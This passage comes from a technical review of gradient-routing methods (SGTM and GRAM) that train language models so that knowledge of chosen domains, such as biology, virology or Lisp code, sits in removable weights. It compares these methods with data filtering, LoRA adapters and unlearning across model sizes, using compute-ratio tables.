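Protecting the incoming weights of the shared units is therefore not enough. Suppose a shared unit has learned from medical articles to respond to the word "membrane". It will also respond to that word in biology text, without any change to its incoming weights. If training on biology text can change the outgoing weights, the unit can learn to predict what biology articles typically mention next, and that knowledge survives the ablation. The output matrices therefore need protection too. Whether the rest of the attention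 weights need it is less clear, because both looser versions let biology text update the output matrices, and neither let it update the rest of the attention weights alone.

The 2024 method also leaves output matrices open, yet it achieved a better tradeoff than the two looser SGTM versions. The comparison is hard to interpret because the model it produced learned so little overall. Its final losses on both biology and other subjects were about the same as the weakly filtered model's after 20% of its training. This is a surprisingly large setback, given that only 3.7% of the text had masked gradients. Shilov and colleagues attribute it to the mask disrupting the gradients that reach earlier layers. Some of the damage may instead come from ablation, if the shared weights had learned to depend on the removable region.

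Activation masking avoids false gradients in a cruder way, by turning off the shared units while the model processes biology text. The few reserved units then have to predict the text almost alone, and units trained this way may not work well with the rest of the network. Like the 2024 method, activation masking made training less efficient than weak filtering did, but by a smaller margin.

Shilov and colleagues say that the version with joint attention closely resembles memorization sinks. Both have free attention weights and reserved hidden units. But in the design by Ghosal and colleagues, the shared units learn from every text through their incoming weights as well, and each text has its own random set of sinks. The poor result for joint attention thus shows that a partition confined to half of the MLP does not contain all of a model's knowledge of a subject, but it does not test how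 well sinks remove the wording of particular texts, which is the task they were made for.

### The full model before ablation

Keeping the full model for vetted biologists is only worthwhile if it is good at biology. With the standard settings, it was not. Before ablation, its compute penalty on biology was 85%. Although it was trained on all the biology articles, it was only about as good at the subject as an ordinary model with 98 million parameters.

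This is probably because training on the labeled articles could update only 1.7% of the weights. The rest of the network processed biology text but could not adapt to it. Most of the 99% penalty measured after ablation was already there before the researchers deleted anything. Compared with an ordinary model, the full model had a compute ratio of only 15% on biology, and ablation lowered it to 1%. The standard settings therefore mostly prevented the model from learning biology, much as a filter does.

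The researchers tried two looser settings to get a more useful full model. One reserved 128 hidden units per block and let biology text change the output matrices of the MLPs. The other reserved 256 units and opened the embeddings as well. It also treated more of the general articles, 25% instead of 10%, as labeled retain text. The second setting gave the better balance:

| Compute penalty on biology | Before ablation | After ablation |
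|---|---|---|
| SGTM, standard settings | 85% | 99% |
| SGTM, 256 units, with joint output matrices and embeddings | 30% | 88% |
| Weak filter (a single model) | 95% | 95% |

The full model now had a 3% penalty on the neighboring sciences and was 1% better than the ordinary model on general topics. It was still worse than the ordinary model at biology, but the gap was far smaller, equivalent to a drop from 254 to about 213 million parameters.

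In exchange, removal became weaker. An 88% penalty means a compute ratio of 0.12, more than twice the weak filter's 0.05. In percentage terms this is only modestly below filtering, as Shilov and colleagues say, but the ratio is more relevant to a developer worried about the last traces of a capability. The public model would have more biology knowledge than one trained without the labeled articles.

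No setting in this experiment produced both a good full model and a reduced model with less biology knowledge than a model trained on filtered text. Two runs, one on all the text and one on filtered text, would have given a better full model and a more thorough removal, but would have taken twice the compute. A developer could also filter first and then train the version for vetted users on biology, though the researchers cite evidence that this works less well than including the material from the start. They describe their results as early findings, and because they changed several settings at once, it is unclear which change helped most. Testing a larger removable region with the output matrices still protected would have been informative.

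### A second subject and later work with SGTM

To check whether biology was a special case, the researchers repeated the experiment with "Military and warfare" as the forget set. History, biography and transportation replaced the neighboring sciences. As with biology, SGTM had a higher loss on military articles than both filters at any given loss on other subjects, and it finished with a somewhat higher loss on those subjects. The result is therefore less likely to depend on some peculiarity of biology text, but the corpus, classifier and model size were the same in both experiments.

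Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are far from the intended use. Their models are orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones and use an older, simpler architecture. Real hazardous material is probably much rarer than 4% of the training text, which would give the removable region less to specialize on. Biology on Wikipedia is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models were also too weak to give meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, so the researchers relied on losses alone. They also expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, as with a model trained on filtered data.

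As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the measurement of the compute penalties. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) is the closest work, though Wybitul also co-wrote the 2024 paper on gradient routing. They trained six models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using the same topic labels and the same removable region. They applied SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and trained normally before that. They never ablated the region, because they wanted to know whether SGTM changes how the rest of the model represents biology.

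Wybitul and colleagues averaged the vectors from the model's last layer for each test article and measured the distances between subjects. Biology moved away from the general subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Medicine, chemistry and earth science also moved away, but three to four times less, even though SGTM had treated all of these articles alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, since the neighboring articles contain unlabeled biology. That explanation would fit the 38% penalty well, but it remains a guess without an ablation to test it.

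They then applied three post-hoc unlearning methods to each model. At the same increase in biology loss, the models with the most SGTM training suffered about four times less damage on general subjects than the ordinary model under two of the methods, one of which was RMU. Under the third, the damage was 1.3 times less, within the margin of error. So SGTM may be useful as preparation for unlearning, even apart from the ablation. Cloud and colleagues saw a similar effect when they applied RMU to their routed model. Another weakness of the study as a replication is that its listed batch size is 16 sequences, compared with 512 in the original. Unless that number is per processor, these models were trained on far less text.

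Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tested SGTM's rule for forget text on Intern-S2, a large model that had already finished its training. They added new groups of weights as a removable region, then trained the model further on biosecurity texts that could change only those weights. Deleting the new weights lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from about 84% to 68.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Switching them off during training on general text, as SGTM also does, did not help: the score after deletion was 70.2%. The rule controls where the model stores new knowledge but does not move what it had already learned.

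## One removable module per topic, tested on children's stories

SGTM divides a model into shared weights and one removable region, so a single training run yields two models. A developer may need more than two. A vaccine laboratory might need virology but not computer intrusion, a security firm might need the reverse, and the public might get neither. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that extends the earlier work by giving each subject its own removable region. The team includes Cloud, who led the 2024 work on gradient routing, and one of the two advisers on SGTM, so GRAM is not an independent check on that work.

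The first experiment used children's stories and a model small enough for the researchers to train every filtered version as well.

### A core MLP with small modules beside it

In every transformer block, GRAM keeps one large MLP, the core MLP, which is always on. Beside it are several small MLPs called auxiliary modules, one for each topic the developer may want to remove. The core MLP and the modules all receive the same vector, and the layer adds up the outputs of those that are on:

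h_out = sum over i from 1 to N of m_i × E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the vector that enters the layer, E_1 is the core MLP, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. The mask m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off, and m_1 is always 1. Suppose that for one number in the output vector, the core MLP outputs 2.0 and the module for alien stories outputs 0.6. The layer outputs 2.6 with that module on and 2.0 with it off. Ablation means leaving a module's mask at 0 or deleting its weights.

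A GRAM module is in effect a group of extra hidden units alongside those of the core MLP, similar to the 64 hidden units that SGTM reserves in each block. SGTM also reserves an attention head, whereas GRAM shares all its attention heads, along with the core MLPs, embeddings and normalization layers.

Roland and colleagues first called the design a gradient-routed mixture of experts. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a small trained network called a router picks the MLPs that process each token. In GRAM, which has no router, the text's label determines which modules are on during training, and the developer chooses which are on afterward.

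In the story experiment, the core MLP had 1,856 hidden units and each of the four modules had 192. With one module on, the MLP was 2,048 units wide, as in the ordinary and filtered models. Each module had about 1.6 million weights over the eight layers, or 6% of the model. With every module off, the ablated model was about 6% smaller than the filtered models, which put it at a slight disadvantage on every topic.

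### Core batches and topic batches

GRAM has three settings that control training:

| Setting | What it controls | Value for the stories |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor (p_af) | How often the model trains on a topic, relative to the topic's natural share of the data | 1.0 |
| Auxiliary spread (p_as) | The probability that a batch about a topic also updates the shared weights | 0.3 |
| Core robustness (p_cr) | The probability that a core batch also switches on a randomly chosen module | 0.5 |

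A core batch contains stories on topics that have no module. The core MLP is on for every core batch. With probability one half, the program adds no module, and the step updates only the shared weights. Otherwise, it also turns on one of the four modules, chosen at random, and the step updates that module along with the shared weights.

For a batch of alien stories, the model predicts the text with the core MLP and the alien module on and the other three modules off. The training step always updates the alien module. It also updates the shared weights in a random 30% of these batches, because the auxiliary spread is set to 0.3.

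An auxiliary factor of 1 means each topic appears as often as it does in the data. A higher factor repeats a rare topic more often, and the developer trains on fewer core batches to keep total compute the same.

If the 48 topics in the data are equally common, 1,000 batches include about 917 core batches and 21 on each of the four topics with modules. The alien module trains on its own 21 batches and about 115 core batches, so it trains on over five times as much text about other things as about aliens. It can still specialize, because it is on for every alien story but for only one core batch in eight. The shared weights have to predict most core text without the module, and they are seldom updated to correct errors on alien stories, which leaves those errors for the module to correct.

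Setting both probabilities to 0 would give SGTM's strict rules for labeled text. Under those rules, Shilov and colleagues' full model was poor at biology even before ablation. Auxiliary spread addresses this problem by letting some topic batches train the whole network. Anthropic's short explainer, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the simpler case in which the shared weights stay frozen on all topic text, which corresponds to an auxiliary spread of 0.

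### Separate optimizers and separate gradients

GRAM uses one AdamW optimizer for the shared weights and another for each module. A single optimizer that treated a missing gradient as zero could keep changing a module's weights while the model trained on other text. AdamW divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. In this experiment, the first average kept 90% of its old value at each step and the second kept 95%. Suppose a weight in the alien module has no recent gradients, receives one from an alien story, and then receives only zeros. Less than 8% of its total movement would happen in the step for that story, and the rest would happen in later steps.

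AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At the peak learning rate in this experiment, 1,000 steps without a gradient would reduce a module's weights by about 39%. Giving each module its own optimizer keeps its averages and weights unchanged until the next batch that updates it.

Gradient accumulation, a common way to train with large batches on limited memory, adds another complication. The program processes several small batches, adds up their gradients, and takes one step with the total. In GRAM, these small batches may follow different rules. Suppose a core batch gives a shared weight a gradient of 0.2, and an alien batch that is not supposed to update the shared weights gives it −0.6. Their sum, −0.4, would move the weight in the wrong direction, and the program could no longer separate the two gradients.

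Roland and colleagues solve this by freezing parts of the network for each small batch. A frozen part still computes its output and passes gradients back to earlier layers, but it adds nothing to the gradients of its own weights. In the example, the total for the shared weight would stay at 0.2. The researchers worry more about the opposite error, in which core text updates a module it should not. A module has little topic text to learn from, so stray gradients from core text could easily outweigh the gradients from topic text.

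### Four topics out of 48

The stories came from SimpleStories, a collection of 2 million short English stories that a commercial language model generated from prompts. Each prompt specified a topic, a theme, a style and a narrative feature (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025, *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*). The topic serves as the story's label, so nobody needs to classify the stories afterward.

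Each story was labeled with the topic given in its prompt, but the story may not match that topic. To check, Finke and colleagues gave 200 of the stories to the same language model that had written them, along with the full list of 48 topics, and asked it to identify each story's topic. It chose the labeled topic 49% of the time, compared with the 2% expected from guessing. The labels therefore carry information about the stories, and the researchers treat 49% as a lower bound on the labels' quality. But the result also suggests that many stories could be mistaken for stories about another topic.

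Roland and colleagues gave each of the first four topics in alphabetical order its own module: "A Deadline or Time Limit", "Alien Encounters", "Bygone Eras" and "Cultural Traditions". Choosing alphabetically ensured that they didn't select topics for being easy to remove. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the core data. They trained the model for one pass over all the stories.

For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the core stories alone and four on the core stories plus one topic. GRAM imitates these five models with one set of weights by switching on either none of its four modules or one of them. An ordinary model trained on all the data provides the learning curve for the compute ratios. The researchers repeated all training three times with different random seeds.

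The results separate two kinds of text on which the model should stay good. "Core" is the compute ratio on the 44 general topics, and "retain" is the ratio on a topic whose module is on (or whose stories a filtered model trained on). "Forget" is the ratio on topics that are switched off or filtered out. Each figure is an average over the five versions of the model:

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget |
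|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Branching with full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Branching with LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM comes within 0.02 of filtering on all three measures, and the differences are within the margins of error. With every story labeled, GRAM could at best match filtering, and it did so with one training run instead of five. The score of 0.94 on core stories is a small loss compared with the ordinary model, equivalent to about 6% of its training.

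### Why a removed topic still has a ratio of 0.77

The forget ratio of 0.77 is close to the 0.78 of the filtered models, which never trained on those topics. Neither ratio is near zero because most of what helps predict a story about aliens, including grammar, common names, dialogue and the way a short plot usually ends, is also in stories about other things. The models can learn all of this from the 44 core topics, so deleting the alien module should not remove it.

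The small gap in loss behind these figures makes the same point. To convert a loss into a compute ratio, Roland and colleagues fit the ordinary model's learning curve with the formula

L(s) = A × (s + s_0)^(−α),

where s is the training step and A, s_0 and α come from the fit. If α were 0.1 and s_0 were negligible, a ratio of 0.77 would correspond to a loss only 2.6% higher than the ordinary model's. In a small model, there is simply not much knowledge specific to a topic that could be removed.

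The average also hides large differences between topics, as the separate figures from Roland and colleagues show. In the table below, "off" refers to the version with no modules, or to the filtered model trained only on core stories:

| Topic | GRAM, module on | GRAM, all modules off | Filtered, with the topic | Filtered, core only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Deadline or Time Limit | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
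| Alien Encounters | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Cultural Traditions | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bygone Eras | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Most of the result comes from two topics, deadlines and aliens. Removing the module for bygone eras lowers the ratio by only 0.02, which is within the margin of error, and leaving those stories out of a filtered model's training lowers it by 0.06. Other stories apparently teach almost everything the model needs for that topic. Deadlines and aliens have a substantial gap, and GRAM reproduces it well. This is better evidence than the average, which includes two topics with little to remove and so makes GRAM and filtering look more similar.

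The models' stories show a similar change. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, Samuel saw "tiny robots working in the fields." The filtered model, trained only on core stories, produced a dancing broomstick and a robot named Kim. In a second prompt, a boy has ten minutes to light fireworks. With the deadline module on, he worries as the clock ticks down. With it off, he still worries, but about whether the firework will explode.

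These are single samples, so they illustrate the result but add little evidence for it. They read much better than the ungrammatical stories from the model that Cloud and colleagues had ablated to remove the topic of trees.

### Branched models and DEMix

The two branching methods in the comparison start from a model trained only on core stories, then train a separate version for each topic. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a new copy of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices, so the developer can keep one model and swap the additions. Both methods used two core batches for every topic batch in this second phase, and the total amount of training was the same as for the ordinary model.

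Both methods had lower forget ratios than GRAM, but this does not show that they removed the topics better. They never trained the base model on the topics at all, so there was nothing to remove. Their core ratios were also 0.07 to 0.10 lower than GRAM's, because they spent part of the fixed budget on the branches. A model that is worse at stories in general will also be worse at stories about aliens. Roland and colleagues conclude that GRAM has the best overall tradeoff among the methods that use the computing of a single run. That seems right for this experiment, although full fine-tuning was better on the retained topics, at the price of a separate model for each one. (MaxEnt, the post-hoc method, had a forget ratio of 0.84 and so removed less than GRAM did even before any relearning.)

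DEMix, which replaces the shared core MLP with a separate expert for each topic, did far worse than every other method. The researchers attribute this to the imbalance in the data. Each topic expert trains on about 2% of the stories and has no core MLP to draw on, so it must learn basic language from very little text. The results on the topics support this explanation. The ratio was lower on retained topics than on forgotten ones, so a topic's own expert seems to have predicted its stories worse than the core expert did.

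Lack of data can't be the main explanation for the core stories, because the core expert trained on more than 90% of the data and still reached a ratio of only 0.25. The size of the experts or some other part of the setup may have limited its performance. The result supports having an MLP that all topics can use, but it probably understates what a well-tuned DEMix model could do.

### How much topic text should train the shared weights

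The researchers then varied auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 while keeping core robustness at 0.5. The middle row in this table repeats the main result:

| Auxiliary spread | Core | Retain | Forget | Retain minus forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (topic text never updates the shared weights) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| 1 (topic text always updates them) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

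All three ratios rise together. A story about aliens is also a story in English, so training the shared weights on it helps with every topic. At a spread of 0, the shared weights learn nothing from about 8% of the stories, and performance suffers even on the retained topics, since a module of 192 units per layer has to supply everything specific to its topic.

The forget ratio at that setting is 0.69, lower than the filtered models' 0.78, because GRAM's shared weights are weaker in general. Their core ratio is 0.90, compared with 0.96 for filtering. GRAM can't have removed more knowledge of the topics than filtering did, since the filtered models never had any. The lowest forget ratio is therefore not necessarily the best one for a developer, because a ratio well below that of a filtered model is a sign of damage.

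At a spread of 1, topic text trains the shared weights just as it would in an ordinary model, yet ablation still lowers the forget ratio from 1.04 to 0.89. A topic is tied to its module only because the module is always on for that topic and seldom on for anything else. This localizes some of the knowledge, but the forget ratio is about halfway between those of the filtered models and the ordinary model, so much of what the topic's stories taught remains in the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues found something similar with SGTM, where letting biology text update some of the shared weights made removal worse than simple filtering.

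Raising the setting from 0 to 0.3 improves the model on core stories and retained topics without narrowing the gap between retained and forgotten topics. This is a good reason to use a moderate setting, at least when the labels are correct and the topics are as harmless as these. If the forget set held dangerous material, a developer might accept a weaker model to keep that material out of the shared weights entirely.

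### How often modules should be on during core text

In a second set of runs, the researchers varied core robustness and kept auxiliary spread at 0.3. When they kept every module off during core batches, the core ratio was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one module on. The modules had never trained on core stories, so on those stories they added output that the rest of the network had not learned to handle. A user with access to the alien module would get a model that was good at alien stories but noticeably worse at everything else.

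Switching a random module on for 40% to 80% of core batches removed this difference. The model was then equally good at core stories with and without a module, with a core ratio of about 0.93 in both cases. However, this also weakened specialization, and the retain ratio fell from 1.05 to 0.92 over the full range of the setting.

When a module was on for every core batch, the core ratio after ablation dropped to 0.79. This is co-adaptation again, since the shared weights had never predicted core text alone and came to depend on a module being on. Choosing the module at random did not prevent this, because all four modules can learn to make the same contribution to core text. The forget ratio also fell, from 0.77 to 0.71 over the range. Roland and colleagues count this as an improvement, but part of the fall is probably general damage, because the whole ablated model had deteriorated at the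 upper end.

The researchers recommend an auxiliary spread between 0.3 and 0.5 and core robustness between 0.2 and 0.5, though the best choice depends on how the developer plans to use the model. A developer who only wants to release a version with every module deleted doesn't need the modules to work well on core text. For that purpose, a core robustness of 0 gave the best result in these runs, with a core ratio of 0.98 and a forget ratio no higher than in the main experiment.

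### From four topics to 20

A developer might want to control many topics, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of them, again in alphabetical order. They held the amount of training constant and always devoted 20% of it to the topics with modules, so each topic's share of the training text fell from 5% with four topics to 1% with 20.

The core ratio stayed at about 0.88 throughout, and the retain ratio was between 0.89 and 0.91. The forget ratio was between 0.65 and 0.74 and rose modestly as the number of topics grew. The researchers attribute the rise to having less text to specialize each module. The mix of topics may also matter, because the 20-topic average includes 16 topics that the four-topic average does not, and the first experiment showed that topics can differ considerably.

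The case with four topics used the same topics and settings as the main experiment, but its forget ratio was around 0.65 instead of 0.77. The main difference is that the four topics made up 20% of the training text, compared with about 8% in the main experiment. If the ordinary model trained on the same mixture, it learned more about these topics, which widens the gap between it and an ablated model. The shared weights also had less core text to learn from. The forget ratio therefore depends on how common the topic is in training, and a lower ratio in one experiment does not by itself mean that the method worked better.

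Roland and colleagues did not report filtered models for these runs, so it is unclear whether GRAM still matches filtering with 20 topics. The stable gap between retained and forgotten topics does show that the modules keep working side by side. Extra modules add no computation per step, because at most one is on at a time, but they take up memory. The 20 modules have 1.6 million weights each, or about 31 million in total, which is more than the whole ordinary model.

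## Removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code

The modules in the first GRAM experiment had little specialist knowledge to hold, because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. For their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained larger models on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They gave one module each to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a family of programming languages that is rare in general collections of code. Lisp, which isn't dangerous, stands in for private or unusual code that a company might want only some users to get help with.

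### Sixteen billion general tokens and four small domains

The model in the central comparison had 800 million parameters in 24 blocks. Its training text was as follows:

| Text | Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages (core) | FineWeb-Edu | 13.4 billion | 83.2% |
| Code without Lisp (core) | The Stack | 2.4 billion | 14.9% |
| General papers (core) | arXiv | 160 million | 1.0% |
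| Virology | Europe PMC | 40 million | 0.25% |
| Cybersecurity | arXiv | 40 million | 0.25% |
| Nuclear physics | OSTI, arXiv | 40 million | 0.25% |
| Lisp code | The Stack | 40 million | 0.25% |

Three of the four domains consist of research papers, which contain citations, standard section headings and formulas in a typesetting language. If the core data had contained no papers, a model without the virology module would have predicted these features poorly, and the researchers would have mistaken this for a lack of knowledge about viruses. They therefore added general papers from arXiv, an online archive of research, and converted them to text in the same way as the domain papers. This is a good control for cybersecurity, whose papers also come from arXiv, but a weaker one for virology, because biomedical journals have their own formats.

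The labels apply to whole collections, so a FineWeb-Edu page on how influenza spreads counts as core text. The researchers removed Lisp from the core code, but they don't describe removing virology or computer security from the web pages in the same way. Removing virology here therefore means removing what the model learned from 40 million tokens of research papers beyond what it learned from the web pages.

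Each module adds 640 hidden units to every block. A unit has 1,600 incoming and 1,600 outgoing weights, so a module has

2 × 1,600 × 640 × 24 = 49,152,000 weights,

or about 49.2 million. The core MLP keeps its full width of 6,400 units, whereas in the story experiment it was narrower than an ordinary model's. With every module off, the GRAM model is therefore as large as a filtered one.

The training rule was the same as for the stories, with different settings. Half of the domain batches also updated the shared weights, and a fifth of the core batches switched on a random module. Training oversampled Lisp by a factor of four and the other domains by a factor of three, so the four domains made up about 3% of the training instead of 1%.

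### Results with complete labels

The researchers again compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on. The ratios below, from the project page by Roland and colleagues, are averages over these versions. In the last two columns, 1 represents an ordinary model. The figure of 1.25 follows from the module sizes.

| Method | Core | Retain | Forget | Training compute | Weights to store |
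|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 5 | 5 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 1 | about 1.25 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1 | about 1.25 |
| Separate fine-tuned copies | similar | similar | similar | 1 | 5 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 1 | 5 |

GRAM removes the four domains almost as well as filtering, with one training run instead of five. Its core ratio is 0.03 lower, which is within the margins of error. With one module on, it needs about 6% more weights in memory than an ordinary model. MaxEnt, the post-hoc method, had the lowest forget ratio, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect.

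The filtered models' retain ratio of 0.82 is surprisingly low, because a model filtered to keep virology was trained on the same virology papers as the ordinary model. Roland and colleagues think GRAM does better because it learns from all four domains, and training on each helps with the others. That may be part of the reason, but GRAM also trained on the domain text three or four times as often. The filtered models were also held back by how they combined small batches of text, which became clear only in the largest runs. GRAM's advantage on retained domains is therefore weak evidence that the method itself is better than filtering.

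The forget ratio differed widely between domains, which the average does not show. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The model lost nearly all of its ability in Lisp, but it still predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model does three quarters of the way through training. Based on the overall average, the ratio for virology with its module off is about 0.69, assuming it hardly depends on which other module is on.

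Lisp thus accounts for about half of the removal in the average, and it is the only domain that the researchers took out of the core data. Leaving out a few papers has little effect when the web pages stay in, so the ratios for the other domains are high even for filtered models and are not evidence that GRAM failed to isolate the papers. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of virology would also have to find the virology in the web text, and would then face the labeling errors that this experiment avoids.

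The knowledge that ablation removed seems to be specialist. In three example sentences, one each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, ablation raised the loss mainly on words such as "latency", "misclassify" and "fission", and hardly at all on grammatical words. The researchers chose these sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples are not independent evidence of how common it is.

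### Adapters on a filtered model

The main objection to GRAM comes from the LoRA results. Each adapter on the frozen, filtered model had as many weights as a GRAM module and trained on equal amounts of domain and core text. The adapters matched GRAM on core text and on retained domains, needed no more training compute or storage, and had a slightly lower forget ratio.

This alternative is also simpler. The frozen model never trained on the labeled domain text, so none of that text can have leaked into it. The developer can use a standard program for the expensive part of the training. They can also add another domain years later, whereas GRAM requires a list of domains before training starts.

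In an earlier conference abstract, Roland and colleagues still called the method a gradient-routed mixture of experts and claimed that it preserved capabilities better than LoRA. The July 2026 version reports that the two are about equal on real data with complete labels. On the children's stories, the LoRA adapters had a core ratio 0.10 lower than GRAM's, probably because the topics made up more of the data. If each topic story appeared once, training the adapters took about a quarter of the whole training budget. It took roughly 2.5% with the rarer domains in the later experiment, which left far more training for the core.

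Roland and colleagues point out that their test favors adapters because it uses little domain text and short fine-tuning. Other research suggests that low-rank adapters may lack the capacity to learn as much as a model learns in pretraining. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't necessarily favor GRAM. In a separate test on 100-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues swapped the module types, building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and fine-tuning small MLPs onto a filtered model. The swap made little difference to either method. If low-rank adapters were too small for a domain, a developer could therefore try adding MLP modules to the filtered model before turning to GRAM.

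GRAM is distinctive in training its modules together with the rest of the network. Roland and colleagues found two settings in which this seemed to help.

### Several modules switched on together

With four modules that can each be on or off, one GRAM model has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible configurations. Filtering would need 16 training runs to cover them all. Training never switches on more than one labeled module at a time, so it was uncertain whether the modules would work together. The researchers compared the model with only virology on and the model with everything on:

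| Compute ratio | GRAM, virology on | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology on | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 (off) | 0.95 | 0.72 (off) | 0.79 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 (off) | 0.96 | 0.60 (off) | 0.83 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 (off) | 0.84 | 0.10 (off) | 0.84 |

GRAM's modules combine well. The drop in virology is within the margins of error, though core performance appears to fall slightly. The LoRA adapters clearly interfere with one another. With all four on, the model is much worse at core text, and turning on the cybersecurity adapter along with the others improves cybersecurity performance by only 0.07.

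The adapters may combine less well because they duplicate one another's corrections. Suppose the frozen model gives a phrase common in technical papers a score that is 0.5 too low. Because each adapter trains alone, each learns to add 0.5. Any one adapter corrects the score, but turning on all four makes it 1.5 too high. GRAM's shared weights learn from half of the domain batches, so they can pick up the phrase and leave only the differences between domains to the modules. This is only a guess, and Roland and colleagues say they have no clear account of why GRAM combines better.

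The comparison covers only one of the 11 combinations of two or more modules, the one with all four. Pairs will probably interfere less than all four do, but that needs testing. A developer with only a few types of customers could also train an additional adapter for each combination they need, instead of adding existing adapters together. GRAM's advantage matters most when there are many domains and customers want many different subsets of them.

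### Half of the labels missing

In the second setting, the researchers hid the labels of half the training text, both core and domain. They used models with 400 million parameters and about 20 million training tokens per domain. The filtered model and the LoRA base model treated unlabeled text as core text, so they trained on about 10 million tokens of each domain. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabeled text and trained the whole network on it.

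| Method, all modules or adapters off | Core | Forget |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The differences on the forget set are far larger than the margins of error of about 0.01. General weakness cannot easily explain them, because GRAM is only 0.03 behind on core text. Roland and colleagues attribute the differences to absorption. Absorption is GRAM's clearest advantage over adapters, since a developer who trains the base model first has no module in place to absorb what the labels miss.

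However, the researchers had to change the architecture to get good results. They reduced each module from about 10% of the MLP's ordinary width (512 hidden units) to 1.25% (around 61), and cut the core MLP to 95%, so that the model with all modules on was as wide as an ordinary one. All the modules were on for half of the core data, so larger ones may have learned too much from general text, and the shared weights could then have come to depend on them.

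Such small modules may not hold much virology. The researchers tested only the version with all four modules off, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vetted laboratory would get a model that is good at virology. In SGTM, settings that removed biology well also left the full model poor at it. The experiment also doesn't show which modules absorbed the unlabeled virology. If some of it went into the cybersecurity module, a customer with access to that module alone would get it too. The project page describes the result as isolation in the relevant module, which this test can't establish.

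Labels were also missing at random, as in the experiments on trees and Spanish, so the test was easier than one with a real classifier's labels. Roland and colleagues suggest non-random label errors as a subject for future research.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether GRAM keeps working as models grow, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They kept the four domains at 1% of the core data and made each GRAM module about a tenth as wide as the core MLP. In the following figures, only the virology module is on, so the retain ratio is for virology and the forget ratio is an average of the other three domains. For comparison, they trained one kind of filtered model at each size, on core text and virology.

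| Parameters | Core tokens | GRAM, core | GRAM, retain | GRAM, forget | Filtering, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
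| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.96 | 1.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The core ratio stays between 0.90 and 0.96, while the forget ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.42. GRAM and LoRA follow filtering equally closely, and the small gap between GRAM and filtering on the forget set disappears. LoRA has a slightly lower forget ratio than GRAM at every size, so these runs give no reason to prefer GRAM to adapters.

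Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which the core text teaches as well as any domain does. A larger model has already learned these and improves on nuclear physics papers mainly by learning nuclear physics. If it is trained without the papers, it therefore misses a larger share of the ordinary model's gains. This explanation is speculative but fits the high forget ratios for children's stories.

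Lisp alone can't account for the trend. At 800 million parameters its ratio was already 0.07, so it had little room to fall. Even if it had reached zero at 5 billion, the average for cybersecurity and nuclear physics would still have had to fall from about 0.71 to 0.63 or less. The decline seems to slow at the end, with a difference of only 0.01 between the two largest models. But the researchers trained each method only once at these sizes, so a difference that small could be noise.

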